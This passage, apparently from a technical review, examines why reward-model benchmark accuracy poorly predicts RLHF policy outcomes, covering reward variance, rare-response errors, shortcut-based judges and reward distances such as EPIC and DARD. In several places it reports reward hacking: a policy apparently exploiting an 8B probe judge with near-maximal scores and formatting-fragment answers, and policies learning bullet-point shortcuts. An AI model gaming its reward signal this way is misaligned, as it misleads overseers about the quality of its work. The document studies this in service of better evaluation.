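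| Three styles of one right and one wrong GPT-4o solution (RM-Bench) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o, one from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Three of each from varied models, with credit only if every right one beats every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| The same six solutions, averaged over all nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The first design fails because reward models can pick the shorter, human-written solution. This shortcut led the group to build RewardMATH. A small OpenAssistant reward model scored 95.1% on the first design, but only 20.2% when GPT-4o rewrote the correct solutions step by step. Its γ was 0.99, so its high benchmark score had almost nothing to do with recognizing correct mathematics.

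Collecting solutions from varied models worked much better than restyling one solution, probably because restyling doesn't change the underlying mistake. Kim and colleagues found some support for this in code, where varied responses predicted best-of-16 results for nine reward models better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. The advantage was less certain in safety because the outcome depended on a judge model.

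The last two rows are the basis for the paper's warning about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The design that tracks γ most closely predicts PPO results less well than the design just below it. A simpler explanation is that γ comes from best-of-N results, so a benchmark tuned to match it becomes a better test of best-of-N. The strict rule penalizes any wrong solution that scores above a right one, which matters because best-of-N keeps only the top response. PPO learns from the scores of many responses, so the average over pairs may suit it better.

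However, the evidence for a loss of predictive accuracy is weak. Squared correlations of 0.74 and 0.83 correspond to ordinary correlations of 0.86 and 0.91, and with ten reward models a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.34 in a test that accounts for both correlations using the same reward models). The PPO scores ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% on 500 problems, a difference of 21 problems. The difference between the first and last rows is much better supported than the difference between the last two.

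### Best-of-N as a predictor of training

Best-of-N takes more compute than a benchmark but much less than PPO, so it would be a good substitute for PPO if it ranked reward models the same way. In the Mistral experiment it mostly did, with a correlation of 0.85 between best-of-64 and PPO results.

In a second comparison, from Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues used each of six scalar reward models to select among 16 responses from a 0.5B Qwen policy, then to train that policy with PPO. A judge model scored the selected responses and the trained policies against each user's criteria. Both sets of scores ranked the reward models in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94.

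Benchmark accuracy was a much worse predictor, with correlations of 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. A random ordering of six reward models reaches 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time, although the paper presents these correlations as strong and as higher than those of two earlier benchmarks. The paper's narrow confidence intervals describe each reward model's accuracy on roughly 1,000 pairs and don't account for having only six reward models. The least accurate reward model, InternLM2 1.8B, trained the second-best policy. The 20B version was about 12 points more accurate but trained the worst policy, which ended up below the untrained one.

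Best-of-N results don't reliably predict PPO results when the reward models come from different lineages. Among the 14 reasonable reward models in the RewardBench 2 experiment, best-of-16 and PPO results had a correlation of −0.54, because the Llama-based models produced the highest best-of-16 scores and the lowest PPO scores. Some papers check their benchmark scores only against best-of-N, as *PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does for a suite of counseling conversations. A reported correlation with "downstream performance" may therefore provide no evidence about training.

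### How much of the weakness is small samples

The studies are small, and many of their reward models are closely related, so these results don't show that accuracy is unimportant. The table gives approximate 95% intervals, using the number of reward models as the sample size.

| Study | Use | Reward models | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
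| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-1,280 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.61 | −0.03 to 0.90 |
| Kim and colleagues, averaged pairs | PPO | 10 | 0.91 | 0.66 to 0.98 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 | 0.2 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues, matched and not deliberately bad | PPO | 9 | −0.26 | −0.79 to 0.49 |
| Ma and colleagues | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

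A true correlation of about 0.7 would fit every interval for PPO and DPO except the one for matched reward models, and restriction of range should lower that one. The studies disagree partly because they include different candidates. Those in the math experiment ranged from a reward model no better than chance to one that raised accuracy to 56%, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The experiment's correlation of 0.91 is also probably too high because it comes from one of the best of 16 designs.

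A correlation also doesn't show how much the choice of reward model matters. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation was weak because all of them produced about equally good policies, so picking any of them would have lost a developer at most about a point. Small samples are a less likely explanation for the lineage effect, where two separately trained reward models led to losses of about 5 and 6 points despite better benchmark scores.

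For best-of-N, a varied benchmark with prompts like the intended ones is a good way to narrow a long list of reward models, but it is less reliable for choosing among the last few. For PPO, it can rule out bad reward models, but the developer should build the remaining candidates on the same base model as the policy and compare them in short training runs.

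## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Preference accuracy measures whether a reward model ranks a fixed set of responses correctly. Policy-gradient training also depends on how far apart the scores are and on how the reward model scores responses that the policy starts to write only during training. A reward model may also rank responses correctly by using a shortcut that stops working once the policy has learned it.

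### Scores that are too close together

Policy-gradient training makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's average for the prompt, and less likely if it scores below. Leaving out the KL penalty, the expected update for a prompt $x$ follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average score and $\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the direction in which the weights must move to make $y$ more likely. If the likely responses all score about the same, the difference in parentheses is close to zero for nearly everything the policy writes, and the policy hardly changes.

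Reward variance measures how much those scores differ:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The variance of the reward is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Responses that the policy rarely produces contribute little to this average, so the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

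In the following example, both reward models rank four responses perfectly and use the same range of scores.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | about 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | about 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Confused | about 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | one in a million | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model B uses almost its whole range to separate gibberish from everything else, and the policy almost never writes gibberish, so the reward variance is about 0.0003, compared with 0.17 for model A. The gaps between likely responses are 25 times smaller than under model A, so without a KL penalty, training on model B takes about 25 times as long. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, longer training doesn't help, because the best policy under model B gives the clear answer only 40% of the time, compared with 99% under model A. Best-of-N selection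 makes the same choices with either model.

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance always slows training. Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount, and let $\bar V$ be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Then

$$t \;\ge\; C\,\bar V^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights. The bound holds for gains in the true reward as well as in the reward model's own score. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, because the gradient might grow quickly. The proof shows that low variance also limits how fast it can grow. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer, and the actual time may increase by more.

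Two further theorems follow from this bound. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and a far less accurate one that raises it quickly. The accurate model gives all likely responses nearly the same score, as model B does. The inaccurate one scores one good response far above the rest and ranks the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%, but the policy quickly learns to write the good response. The more detailed theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy levels, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models are generally slow.

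The other theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy being trained. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one reward model gives a high score only to the first and another only to the second. A policy that often writes the first response but almost never the second learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes the second response but almost never the first.

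The bound applies to ordinary language models, but the two theorems assume a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. All three results assume exact gradients and very small training steps.

### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They made five reward models by varying the share of training prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy. The remaining prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses, and ArmoRM labeled all the pairs. A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores, compressed into a narrower range without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring variance.

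| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| *Gold model itself* | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained on the squeezed gold scores improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models. Even the policy trained on the unmodified gold scores improved more slowly than the policy trained on one of the imperfect models for the first couple of epochs (passes through the prompts). After one epoch, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Averaging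 variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

These correlations come from only six reward models, so the 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. Among the five trained reward models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999, so either could explain which of the five trained the best policy. The case for variance as a separate cause depends on the squeezed scores, which the researchers built to have low variance, and on the run with the gold model. They acknowledge that the negative correlation with accuracy reflects their choice of reward models.

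The experiment also lasted only six epochs and used a gold model in place of people. Longer training can lead to overoptimization, so accuracy matters more as training continues. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

High variance doesn't make up for low accuracy. In a second experiment, the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama policies on four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest RewardBench score but the highest variance for every policy. Training on it produced the largest gains in its own score, but these gains didn't carry over to the gold score. The best reward model differed from policy to policy, as the theorem predicts. This may partly explain why reward models from another lineage did badly in the RewardBench 2 experiment, but Malik and colleagues did not report reward variance.

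Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold, but it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimate, which comes from a few sampled responses. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary tests that rescaling didn't change the pattern. GRPO normally does something similar by dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation. Nearly equal scores then produce full-sized updates, but these may depend on differences too small to mean anything.

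### Later evidence on reward variance

An independent study from August 2026 also found that the most accurate reward model trained the worst policy, though probably for a different reason. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used five judges that decide whether a science answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Four were probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal features, and the fifth wrote out its verdicts. The researchers trained the same 4B policy with GRPO on each judge, and GPT-4o graded the results.

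| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The untrained policy scored 0.232. After training, the 8B probe gave almost identical scores to different answers to the same question, with a standard deviation of 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7B probe. Xie and colleagues suggest that the 8B probe left GRPO with too little variation to learn from.

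However, they measured the variance at the end of training, when the 8B probe's average score was 1.000, the maximum. Slow optimization had therefore not held the policy back. More likely, the policy had learned to exploit the probe, so its scores were all close to the maximum. One of its answers consisted partly of repeated formatting fragments and got 0 from GPT-4o. Measuring the variance before training would help distinguish slow optimization from exploitation. The study also used one training run per judge and measured variance on only eight questions.

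A reward model that starts with high variance may lose it during training. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, report that scores for the same prompt often become nearly identical late in training, as the policy's responses grow more alike. Variance also depends on how the score is calculated. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), averaging all the criteria in a rubric gave a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.17 for the accuracy criteria alone. Averaging tends to lower variance because a response that does well on one criterion may do badly on another.

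*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct follow-up, but it comes largely from the same Princeton group, so it is not an independent replication. The researchers trained four policies on each of 13 reward models, with three runs per combination. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain less well than accuracy on the training prompts did.

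They also show that some mistakes speed up training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 20% of the time and bad ones (reward −1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.62. In their simplified setting, the push toward each response is its probability times its advantage over the average:

$$\text{excellent: } 0.01 \times 1.62 = 0.016 \qquad\qquad \text{mediocre: } 0.20 \times 1.42 = 0.284$$

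The policy therefore moves toward the mediocre response about 18 times as fast and can get stuck there. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight toward the excellent one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when the excellent response is rare enough at the start.

They observed a similar effect when training a 1.7B policy to follow two formatting rules at once. When the policy already followed one rule much more often than the other, giving half credit for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only full success sometimes taught it both.

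These results led to a modified accuracy measure that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average, since training will usually make those responses less likely anyway. The modified measure generally predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlations were still below 0.4. Reward variance and the modified measure therefore explain only part of the gap between accuracy and training results.

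### Errors on responses that the test set lacks

A low error on a test set doesn't guarantee a good policy, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure a reward model's error as the average size of its mistakes on a data distribution $D$, relative to the range of the true reward:

$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)|}{\text{range of } r^*}\right]$$

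The argument has three premises:

1. The developer knows only that this error is below some threshold $\varepsilon$.
2. Optimization finds a policy with the highest possible score under the reward model $\hat r$.
3. Some policy with high regret writes only responses that together have a probability below $\varepsilon$ under $D$.

Some reward model therefore passes the test but leads to that bad policy. One such model gives the true reward everywhere except on the bad policy's responses, which it scores slightly above the best possible true reward, so the bad policy gets the highest score. These errors are large, but so rare under $D$ that the average error stays below $\varepsilon$.

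Choosing a different test distribution doesn't solve the problem when a prompt has many terrible responses. If it has more than $1/\varepsilon$ of them, at least one must have a probability below $\varepsilon$ under any test distribution. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$, 101 terrible responses are enough, and any prompt has far more than that.

The same construction also exposes a weakness in preference accuracy. If the flawed response has a probability of one in a million, it appears in about two pairs per million and lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.0002 percentage points. A test with 10,000 pairs has a 2% chance of including it.

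A KL penalty seems to solve this, but Fluri and colleagues prove that the problem can remain. Solving the relationship behind DPO for the best policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The score is in the exponent, so a modest overestimate can make up for a tiny starting probability. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary responses have a true reward of 1, and a worthless response has a true reward of 0 and a starting probability of one in a million. If the reward model gives the worthless response 2.84 and scores the rest correctly, the policy that maximizes the training objective produces the worthless response 99% of the time. The reward model's average error on the starting policy's responses is only 0.000003, so on-policy testing before training would not reveal the problem.

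The theorem shows only that such a reward model exists, not that ordinary training produces one. Low error does guarantee low regret if the test covers every response well enough. If each response to a prompt has a probability of at least $d$ under the test distribution, a reward model with average error $\varepsilon$ can lead to a normalized regret of at most $\varepsilon/d$ without a KL penalty. For a task with 1,000 possible answers, all equally common in the test, an error of 0.0001 limits regret to 0.1. The bound is useless for text because there are too many possible responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token replies, so the same guarantee would require an error below $10^{-48}$.

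With a KL penalty, training also can't make the policy worse if coverage is full and the error is small enough, unless the starting policy was already the best one under the penalty. Limiting the scores helps too. If they lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can make any response at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely. For $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000, so a one-in-a-million response could make up at most 2.2% of the final policy's output.

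Fluri and colleagues describe the best policy under the reward model, which real training may never reach. Shang and colleagues prove that, for a simplified policy and a limited training time, the reward model's mistakes on sufficiently improbable responses hardly affect the result of training. But that time limit grows only with the logarithm of how rare the responses are, so going from one in a million to one in a trillion roughly doubles it. Real policies can also reach a rare response in stages. A policy that is rewarded for adding one list to an answer may go on to write answers made entirely of lists, which it would almost never have written at the start.

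Updating the reward model during policy training is one possible remedy. Huang and colleagues give the reward model access to the policy's changing internal features and keep adjusting the reward model's final layers. This raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points over ordinary RLOO. The gain doesn't show how much of the problem came from new kinds of responses, because the method also pushes scores for the same prompt further apart. The method builds its new preference pairs from the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, so it can't directly correct a response that the reward model wrongly ranks first.

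### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some errors on new responses are predictable because the reward model was already relying on a shortcut. Suppose the better response has more bullet points in 75% of test pairs. A judge that only counts bullet points will be 75% accurate, which is about as well as many real judges predict human preferences. But once a policy has learned to fill every answer with bullet points, counting them no longer helps identify the better answer.

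A judge that explains its verdicts may reveal such a shortcut. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has frozen during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but only because that reply's advice is in a bulleted list.

Lai and colleagues compared each judge's explanation with a reference explanation written by Gemini 3 Pro, which had seen the correct label or, for one dataset, human annotators' comments. Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether the judge had identified the main reason for the verdict. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reason right. If a judge gives the right verdict on 75% of pairs but the wrong reason for 40% of those, its fidelity score is 45%.

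The researchers then used PPO to train copies of Qwen3-8B on different judges. Two of the judges had almost the same accuracy but very different fidelity scores.

| Test | Qwen3-14B: accuracy | RRM-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-14B: fidelity | RRM-32B: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 44.5% | 30.6% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 65.2% | 65.1% | 41.1% | 24.5% |

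Both policies kept earning higher rewards during training. The one trained on Qwen3-14B also kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained on RRM-32B got worse.

Across all the judges used for training, accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the trained policy's average test score, compared with 0.95 for fidelity. The published scores imply that there were seven judges and that RRM-32B has a large effect on the comparison. The last two columns below are based on the other six judges.

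| Test | Accuracy, all judges | Fidelity, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better, but its lead is much smaller and, with only six judges, could easily be due to chance. RRM-32B belongs in the comparison because a good test should detect a judge that ruins a policy. But one failure is weak evidence that fidelity would detect others.

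Training a judge only to get the label right can make its explanations worse. When Lai and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reason rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. The policy trained on the new judge averaged 59.4 on the outside tests, compared with 59.1 with the original. When they rewarded the judge only if both the label and the reason were right, the policy's average rose to 61.7. With the 8B judge, label-only training improved accuracy on two of the three tests and left it unchanged on the third, but the policy's average fell from 58.1 to 57.6.

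Part of the fidelity score measures agreement with Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and compared the judges' explanations with them. The researchers checked Gemini's comparisons against human ones on only 53 examples, though agreement was high (an F1 score of 0.90). A preference can also have more than one good reason. And a judge's written explanation may not reflect what determined its verdict, so a judge could learn to give better reasons while still relying on the shortcut. The better results after training on reasons suggest that the explanations matter, but a stronger check would be to remove the supposed shortcut, such as the bullet points, and see whether the verdict changes.

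### Which test reveals each problem

| Problem | Best-of-N selection | Policy-gradient training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores too close together | No effect, because only the order matters | Slow progress, and less change under a fixed KL penalty | Reward variance on the starting policy's responses |
| Errors on responses missing from the test | Little effect until N is large enough to sample them | Can grow as the policy changes | New labels for responses from training checkpoints |
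| Right verdicts for the wrong reasons | Harmful if the policy's responses differ in the misleading feature | More harmful, because the policy learns to produce the feature | Checks of a judge's reasons, or rewrites that change only the feature |

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N, whatever its variance. Like best-of-N, DPO on pairs labeled by the reward model uses only the order of the scores, so low variance matters much less for DPO than for PPO or GRPO.

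Measuring reward variance takes little compute. The evaluator samples about 16 responses to each training prompt, scores them and averages the variance within each prompt. To compare reward models, the evaluator first puts their scores on a common scale, for example by dividing each model's scores by the typical gap between its scores for two responses to the same prompt in a shared, varied test set. Reward variance is most useful for identifying a candidate that barely distinguishes between the policy's likely responses. Among candidates with reasonable variance, accuracy on the same responses is a better guide than higher variance.

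Best-of-N is a poor test for errors on responses too rare to appear among the samples. In the example with the KL penalty, N would have to be about 2 million for best-of-N to move as far from the starting policy as training did. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which three reward models gave similar best-of-N results with a 1B Llama policy, but the gold score soon fell for two of them under PPO.

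A short training run is more informative if the evaluator saves checkpoints and collects new labels for pairs of responses from each one. If accuracy falls from one checkpoint to the next by more than label noise can explain, the policy has moved to responses that the reward model ranks less accurately. If accuracy stays steady but the policy hardly improves, low variance is a more likely cause.

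## How formal distances between reward functions work

A reward distance compares two reward functions directly, without training anything, whereas even a short training run tests a reward model only through the policy it produces. The distance should be zero if optimizing either function would lead to the same behavior, even if they assign very different rewards. It should be large if optimizing one could lead to behavior that scores poorly under the other.

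Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a trained policy can make a bad reward function look good. Suppose people prefer outcome A to B and B to C, but a learned reward function ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on it will still choose A, but if A later becomes unavailable, the policy will choose C, the worst outcome.

### Differences that cannot change behavior

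Researchers developed these distances for games and simulated robots, which they describe as Markov decision processes. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$, the policy picks an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. The reward function $R(s,a,s')$ gives a number for each transition. A policy's return is the sum of these numbers over a run, with the reward $t$ steps after the start multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. In this setting, $J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$.

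Skalse and colleagues point out that the numerical gap between two reward functions is a poor measure of how they differ. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 creates a large gap but doesn't change which policies are better. Multiplying a reward function by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two functions that are numerically almost identical but rank policies in opposite orders.

Positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, is therefore a difference that a distance should ignore. Potential shaping is another. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

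$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping adds a bonus for entering a state with high potential and subtracts the same amount, adjusted for the delay, for leaving it. Over a long run, all the added terms cancel except $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which no policy can influence. In a single-step task, shaping amounts to adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt.

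Suppose a robot can be in a hall or a kitchen, and at each step it either stays or changes rooms. Reward A is 1 for every step that ends in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. Reward B is A plus shaping, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and a potential of 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall.

| Transition | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −2 |
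| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 0 |

A and B rank these policies the same way, even though staying in the kitchen earns nothing under B. For a robot that starts in the hall, going to the kitchen and staying there has a return of 2 under both rewards, moving back and forth forever has a return of 1.33, and staying in the hall has a return of 0. If the robot starts in the kitchen, every policy's return is 2 lower under B than under A, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

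### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first distance of this kind, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step, canonicalization, removes any shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are a state, an action and a next state drawn independently from chosen distributions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving $s$, adds the discounted average for leaving $s'$, and subtracts a constant. Any potential also appears in these averages, so it cancels.

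Under reward B, transitions that start in the hall have an average reward of 1, and those that start in the kitchen have an average of −1, counting a stay in the same room as a transition. The overall average is 0. The reward for going from the hall to the kitchen becomes 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 − 0 = 0.5. When the same calculation is done for all four transitions, A and B both become 0.5 for transitions that end in the kitchen and −0.5 for those that end in the hall.

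The second step computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalized rewards over a set of transitions, which the evaluator draws from a coverage distribution. The last step converts the correlation into a distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Correlation ignores scale, so the distance between equivalent rewards is 0. It is about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The distance between A and B is 0, but without canonicalization it would be 0.38. A reward that gives 1 for changing rooms is 0.71 away from both A and B.

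Correlating the returns of whole runs fails when runs start in different states, because the leftover $-\Phi$ varies from run to run. In one of Gleave and colleagues' tests, this method gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

EPIC also limits regret. If $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$ are the best policies under rewards A and B, then

$$J_A(\pi_A^*) - J_A(\pi_B^*) \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

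where $\|R_A\|_2$ measures the overall size of the rewards. $K$ measures gaps in coverage: at any time step, neither policy may make a transition more than $K$ times as likely as the coverage distribution does. With 10 states, 4 actions, uniform coverage and $\gamma = 0.9$, $K$ can be as high as 400, so the multiplier on $\|R_A\|_2$ would be 64,000. The bound proves that regret vanishes as the distance approaches zero, but it is little help in interpreting a distance of 0.1.

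The formula for EPIC deliberately omits the environment's transition probabilities, because a reward function may later be used in a different environment. In one small grid, two reward functions give a robot the same best policy if every move succeeds, but their EPIC distance is 0.27. If the robot sometimes slips, the best policy takes a detour around a cliff under only one of them.

### EPIC in PointMaze

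Gleave and colleagues tested whether EPIC predicts the results of training in PointMaze, a simulation in which a point must get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four reward functions from synthetic data, measured each one's distance to the true reward, and trained policies on them in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a deceptive reward, Mirage, which matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Returns closer to zero are better.

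| Reward function | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
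| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC clearly separates the two good learned rewards from the two bad ones, even when the wall moves. But the experiment has only four learned rewards, in two distant groups, so it can't show whether EPIC would rank similar candidates correctly. After the wall moved, the reward learned from preferences trained a better policy than the true reward did.

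The two bad rewards would have passed a common check. The method that learned them trains a policy alongside each reward, and both policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. The rewards failed only when the researchers used them to train new policies from scratch.

Mirage shows how much the distance depends on which states the data covers. Random movement rarely reaches the deceptive spot and an expert almost never does, so the distance computed from either is close to zero, even though a policy trained on Mirage fails completely. Mixing random and expert movement reaches the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40. A low average error on a test set can likewise hide serious errors on cases the test set rarely includes.

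### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC averages over transitions between every pair of states, including pairs that no single move connects. A learned reward function was not trained on such transitions, so the rewards it assigns them may be meaningless. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

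Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses the environment's transition probabilities, or a learned model of them, to choose more realistic transitions:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state the environment can reach from $s$ in one step, and $S''$ is one it can reach from $s'$. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC. The last term can still include impossible transitions, but they are less extreme than EPIC's. If a robot moves one square at a time along a line, canonicalizing its move from square 1 to square 2 may involve a jump from 0 to 3, but never one from 0 to 50.

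Wulfe and colleagues compared the two distances in Bouncing Balls, where the policy must avoid moving obstacles, and Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The table gives distances to the true reward, computed on transitions from random actions.

| Learned reward function | EPIC | DARD | Return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, from reward values | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, from preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
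| Reacher, from reward values | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Reacher, from preferences | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, both rewards are about as far from the true reward under EPIC as an unrelated reward would be, although policies trained on them performed well. Impossible transitions seem to be the cause, because the first reward function's EPIC distance fell to 0.014 when the researchers also trained it on such transitions. In Reacher, DARD ranks the two rewards correctly and EPIC does not. But their DARD distances are close together, although one policy earned less than half as much return as the other, so the size of a distance is a poor guide to how much return a policy loses.

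DARD mostly compares noise when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as they do when a robot moves in tiny steps and the reward changes smoothly. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, where EPIC had worked well.

Both distances also work less well when the evaluator has rewards for only some of the transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10-by-10 grid, which has 10,000 pairs of states but fewer than 400 possible moves to a neighboring square. The usual estimate of EPIC in effect counts a missing reward as zero, so the shaping no longer cancels. The paper's own distance, SRRD, adds four averages to the formula, chosen so that most of the transitions it needs are likely to be in the data.

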